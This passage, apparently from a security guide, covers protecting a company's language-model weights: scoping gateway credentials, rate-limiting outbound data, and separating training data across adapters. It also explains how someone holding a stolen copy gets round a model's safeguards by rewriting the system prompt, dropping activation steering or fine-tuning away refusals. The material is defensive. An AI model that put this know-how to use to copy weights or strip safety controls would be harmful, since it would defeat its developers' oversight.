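An attacker who copies the weight files doesn't need to imitate the model. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two minutes. If the gateway's cloud credentials also give access to the storage where the company keeps its HR-finance model, an attacker who breaks into the gateway can steal the model. The gateway needs only permission to send requests to the model's server, so its credentials shouldn't cover that storage.

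The company can also limit how fast data leaves the model's server. Text answers are small, so 60,000 answers an hour at two kilobytes each average only about 33 kilobytes a second. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying all 14 gigabytes of the model's weights would take about 39 hours, which gives the company time to notice. An adapter with 1.6% as many weights would take only 37 minutes to copy, so the limit protects adapters much less.

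Once a model's weights are on someone else's computer, that person can run the model without going through a gateway. The same is true if the developer publishes the weights deliberately. The developer can release a safer version later, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

Restrictions inside a model remain when someone copies it, but most are easy to get around. If the model relies on a role stated in its system prompt, whoever has the copy writes that prompt and can choose any role. If a separate program steers the model's activations while it runs, they can leave that program out.

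Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove most of them, as OpenAI did to make GPT-5.6-Cyber. This example shows that a refusal can disappear while the ability it blocked remains, though not how much effort an outsider would need, since OpenAI used its own resources. Because fine-tuning can remove refusals, permission to fine-tune a model should be an administrator's right, separate from permission to call it.

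Separating the data before training still helps after a theft. Someone who steals the general model and the HR adapter gets what the model learned about HR, but can't extract finance records that neither was trained on. This only works if the company keeps the finance adapter in separate storage with separate credentials.
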